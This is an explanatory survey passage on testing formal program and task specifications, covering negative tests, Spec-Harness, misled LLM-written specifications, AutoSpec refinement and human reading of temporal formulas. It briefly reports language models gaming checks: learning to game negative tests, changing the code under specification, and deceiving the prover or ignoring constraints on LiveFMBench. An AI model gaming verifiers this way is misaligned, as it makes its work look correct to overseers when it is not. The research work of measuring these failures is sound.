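Researchers have studied negative tests mostly for program specifications, such as Dafny contracts, and not for temporal formulas. If a function is deterministic, each input has exactly one correct output, so any other output is a negative test. A delivery task, however, has many acceptable runs, so an altered run may be just as good as the original.

To train its specification-writing models, *SpecRL* builds such tests by running existing Dafny code and changing the output. One example uses a function that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. For the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, the correct output is 5, and the altered outputs are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. A fourth test pairs the empty list with 99. A specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects 3 but accepts the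 other three wrong outputs, so it scores 1/4. Also requiring the result to be in the list raises the score to 3/4. Rejecting the remaining wrong output requires a clause for empty lists.

Half of the training reward depends on this score, and a specification earns that half only if the code provably meets it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of negative tests rejected rose from 18.2% to 24.3% on programs outside the training set. Without the proof requirement, a smaller model's specifications rejected more negative tests (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but fewer of the specifications were provable than before reinforcement learning. A model can therefore learn to game negative tests too.

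Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, measured how much verified specifications actually constrain. They used Java methods and contracts from six language models and two older tools. For each method, Spec-Harness fixes an input and an output, then asks a verifier to prove either that the contract accepts the pair or that it rejects it. If the verifier can prove neither, the test doesn't count. The method produces four scores:

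- the share of correct outputs that the postcondition accepts
- the share of altered outputs that it rejects
- the share of valid inputs that the precondition accepts
- the share of inputs on which the method fails that the precondition rejects

In one example, a method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. The model's contract for this method passes the verifier, but its postcondition is too weak and its precondition is too strong. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so it allows "a" to become "Q". The precondition excludes "+", which the method handles correctly. A single overall score wouldn't show that the postcondition needs strengthening and the precondition needs weakening.

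The results for 14,934 contracts that had already passed the verifier were as follows.

| Property of the verified contract | Share |
|---|---|
| It has no postcondition | 22.7% |
| The model changed the code | 5.6% |
| Either of these | 25.7% |
| It accepts at least three quarters of correct outputs | 65.2% |
| It rejects at least three quarters of altered outputs | 40.1% |
| It does both | 35.6% |

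Contracts in the third row score zero on everything, because they either place no condition on the result or describe a different program. The older tool Houdini had the highest verification rate, 94.2% on one of the two benchmarks, but only 2% of the methods there received a contract that met the standard in the last row. Houdini starts from templates and deletes the conditions that the verifier disproves. The verifier never disproves a precondition, so contradictory preconditions remain. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified contracts with a postcondition, no valid input meets the precondition, so the contract holds vacuously.

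The scores are a rough measure, since two human raters agreed with the standard in the last row on 67 of 100 contracts. Still, the scores help when an agent can see them while writing contracts. With this feedback, the coding agent Codex produced adequate contracts for 75% of methods on one benchmark, up from 60%, and for 41% on the other, up from 25%, measured on tests that it hadn't seen. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, although fewer of its contracts passed the verifier, because a stronger postcondition is harder to prove.

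Comparing a new specification with a reference, as *Re:Form* does, can go wrong if the reference is weak. *SpecRL* gives the example of a function that searches a list for a name and returns whether it found it. The reference specification requires a match to exist if the function returns true, but places no condition on returning false, so a function that always returns false satisfies it. A model trained to write specifications at least as strong as the reference got full reward for one that also covered a match in first place, but not later matches. That specification rejected five of eight negative tests, while the reference rejected two and the specification from the model trained on negative tests rejected all eight.

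More careful references take experts a long time to write. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had experts write specifications for all 164 problems in a standard programming benchmark, which took several person-weeks. They then tested specifications from six models on an average of 756 correct cases and ten wrong ones per problem. The share of specifications that passed ranged from 1.2% to 28.0%. But to pass, a model must prove that the specification accepts every correct case, and the best prover managed this for only 30.5% of the experts' specifications. The low scores therefore partly reflect weak proving, and newer models are much better at proving.

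### When the program is wrong

Tests based on a program's own output are reliable only if the program is correct. If a bug made the function that should return the largest number return the smallest, the tests would count 1 as the correct output for the list above and 5 as wrong. A specification that described this buggy behavior exactly would get a perfect score.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested the specifications that language models write when the code may be wrong. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs, 903 of them incorrect, for 500 contest problems. They gave three models the problem description and a program, without saying whether the program was correct, and had them write a specification. An incorrect program should fail verification against a specification that matches the problem description.

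Between 24% and 26% of the incorrect programs, depending on the model, received a specification that was well-formed and consistent with the description. Most of the others failed for reasons such as syntax errors, wrong requirements or specifications too complex to classify. The 185 specifications that passed verification against incorrect programs were more dangerous. Wang and colleagues classified 111 of them as misled, because they matched the program's faulty behaviour, and 74 as too weak to expose the bug. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three models, 27 of 33 were misled. The classification relies on test cases and agreed only moderately with human analysis, but weakness was clearly not the only problem. Negative tests built from the faulty program would catch weak specifications, but misled ones would score well on them.

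Selecting specifications by whether they verify makes this worse, because it favours those that repeat the program. On correct programs, models that saw only the code produced verifiable specifications 22.7% of the time, compared with 18.5% when they also saw the description. In one case, the model's specification followed the description's recursive definition of a shape, which the verifier couldn't connect to the formula in the code. A specification copied from the code passed immediately. When a model first worked out the requirements from the description alone and then refined the specification with feedback, the share of successes on incorrect programs rose from 25.0% to 29.5%.

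Some models also exploit the verifier. In *LiveFMBench* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark of C programs, accuracy fell by about 20% when the researchers excluded answers that deceived the prover or ignored constraints in the given code.

### Refining a task after failed training

For temporal task specifications, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2026), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, use failed training runs to add missing detail. Their tool, AutoSpec, works with tasks made up of steps such as "reach this region while staying inside that one". It trains an agent, finds steps on which the agent succeeds too rarely, and tries several repairs:

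- shrink the target region to the part that successful runs reached, or the safe region to exclude places where runs failed
- add a waypoint at the midpoints of successful runs
- restrict where a step starts to places from which the agent tends to succeed
- add a route through another region that the task already mentions

In one maze, the goal region included a blocked room from which the agent couldn't escape. Cutting that room out of the goal raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. In another, the shortest path led through a narrow passage where the agent often failed, and excluding the area around the passage raised the rate from 30% to 75%. The formula's author didn't have to know about either problem. But AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from, so it couldn't help when one training algorithm never completed the later steps.

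Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original. Refinement can therefore narrow what the agent may do, but can't remove a requirement that the designer included by mistake. It also adds only what helps the agent satisfy the original formula. For the delivery robot, AutoSpec might add a requirement to avoid a corner where the wheels tend to slip onto wet floor. But a run that breaks the vase and delivers the parcel counts as a success, so the broken vase wouldn't lead AutoSpec to add a requirement to protect it. Refinement could even make the damage harder to avoid. If most successful runs take the short route past the pedestal, a waypoint at their midpoints may lie beside the pedestal, and the refined task would then require the robot to go there.

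### What people see in a formula

A person who knows what the designer wants could read the formula and look for gaps. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well this works with 62 people, some of them experts in formal methods. Each saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with a specification in signal temporal logic. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game. If not, they had to say whether no plan could meet the specification or some plan could meet it and still lose.

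Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to give that answer, so they were usually right about valid specifications and usually wrong about those that allowed a losing plan, which is the mistake that matters most for finding omissions. Their confidence was almost the same whether they were right or wrong.

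People more familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Translating the symbols into English or arranging them as a decision tree made no significant difference. Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that claimed formal specifications are easy for people to interpret, and found that no paper had tested this on anyone but its own authors. The participants in their study solved a capture-the-flag puzzle for a small payment per correct answer, which differs from professional review, and only 13 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Still, the study gives little support to the idea that people can see what a formula leaves out by looking at it quickly.

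Siu and colleagues also summarise earlier studies, including one in which Greenman and colleagues gave students and researchers who knew LTL three tasks: translating English into LTL, translating LTL into English, and judging whether a trace satisfies a formula. Participants often misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and sometimes left out "always" or "eventually" or added one by accident. They had the most trouble writing formulas and did well at translating them into English. But translating a formula correctly is easier than working out everything it permits. A reader can translate F d into English without noticing that it allows the parcel to fall off the desk afterwards.

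Familiar names can also mislead readers. Vinter and colleagues found that people trained in the specification language Z fell back on everyday reasoning when a formula referred to real things. Someone who reads "the parcel is on the desk" may assume that the parcel stays there, as it normally would after a delivery. A reviewer who checks altered runs like those in the table above has to consider the case where the parcel doesn't stay on the desk.

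### Where missing requirements come from

Suppose two offices use the same delivery formula. One has a valuable vase on a pedestal, and the other has a cardboard box that the robot may knock over. The formula omits something important in the first office but not in the second. A check based only on the formula gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong in one of them. A better check needs another source of information about what people want, such as examples, a reference specification, a written description or a person's judgement. The same argument applies to anything that source leaves out.

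An Anthropic experiment on software bugs shows how much an outside source can help. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 old code containing 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. When the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct, it found 8 of the bugs if it had to infer the rules itself and all 21 if the researchers supplied them. When the model did ordinary code review, supplying the rules raised the number of bugs it found from 11 to 20.

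The researchers knew which rule each bug broke, so giving the model that rule also told it where to look. A designer searching for unknown omissions has no such help. Stronger models recover more of the intent from code alone, and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by code review without the rules. But a three-clause formula for a delivery robot contains far fewer clues to its purpose than code does, since code has clues such as names, comments and the way other functions use a result.

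Comparing a specification with a reference is most useful when many people have already examined the reference. When Claude wrote a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that the proved statement matched the one in Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics, which guards against proving a subtly different theorem. No shared library lists what an office expects of its delivery robot, so the designer has to ask the people who work there. They may not think to mention an expectation, such as leaving the vase intact, until the robot violates it.
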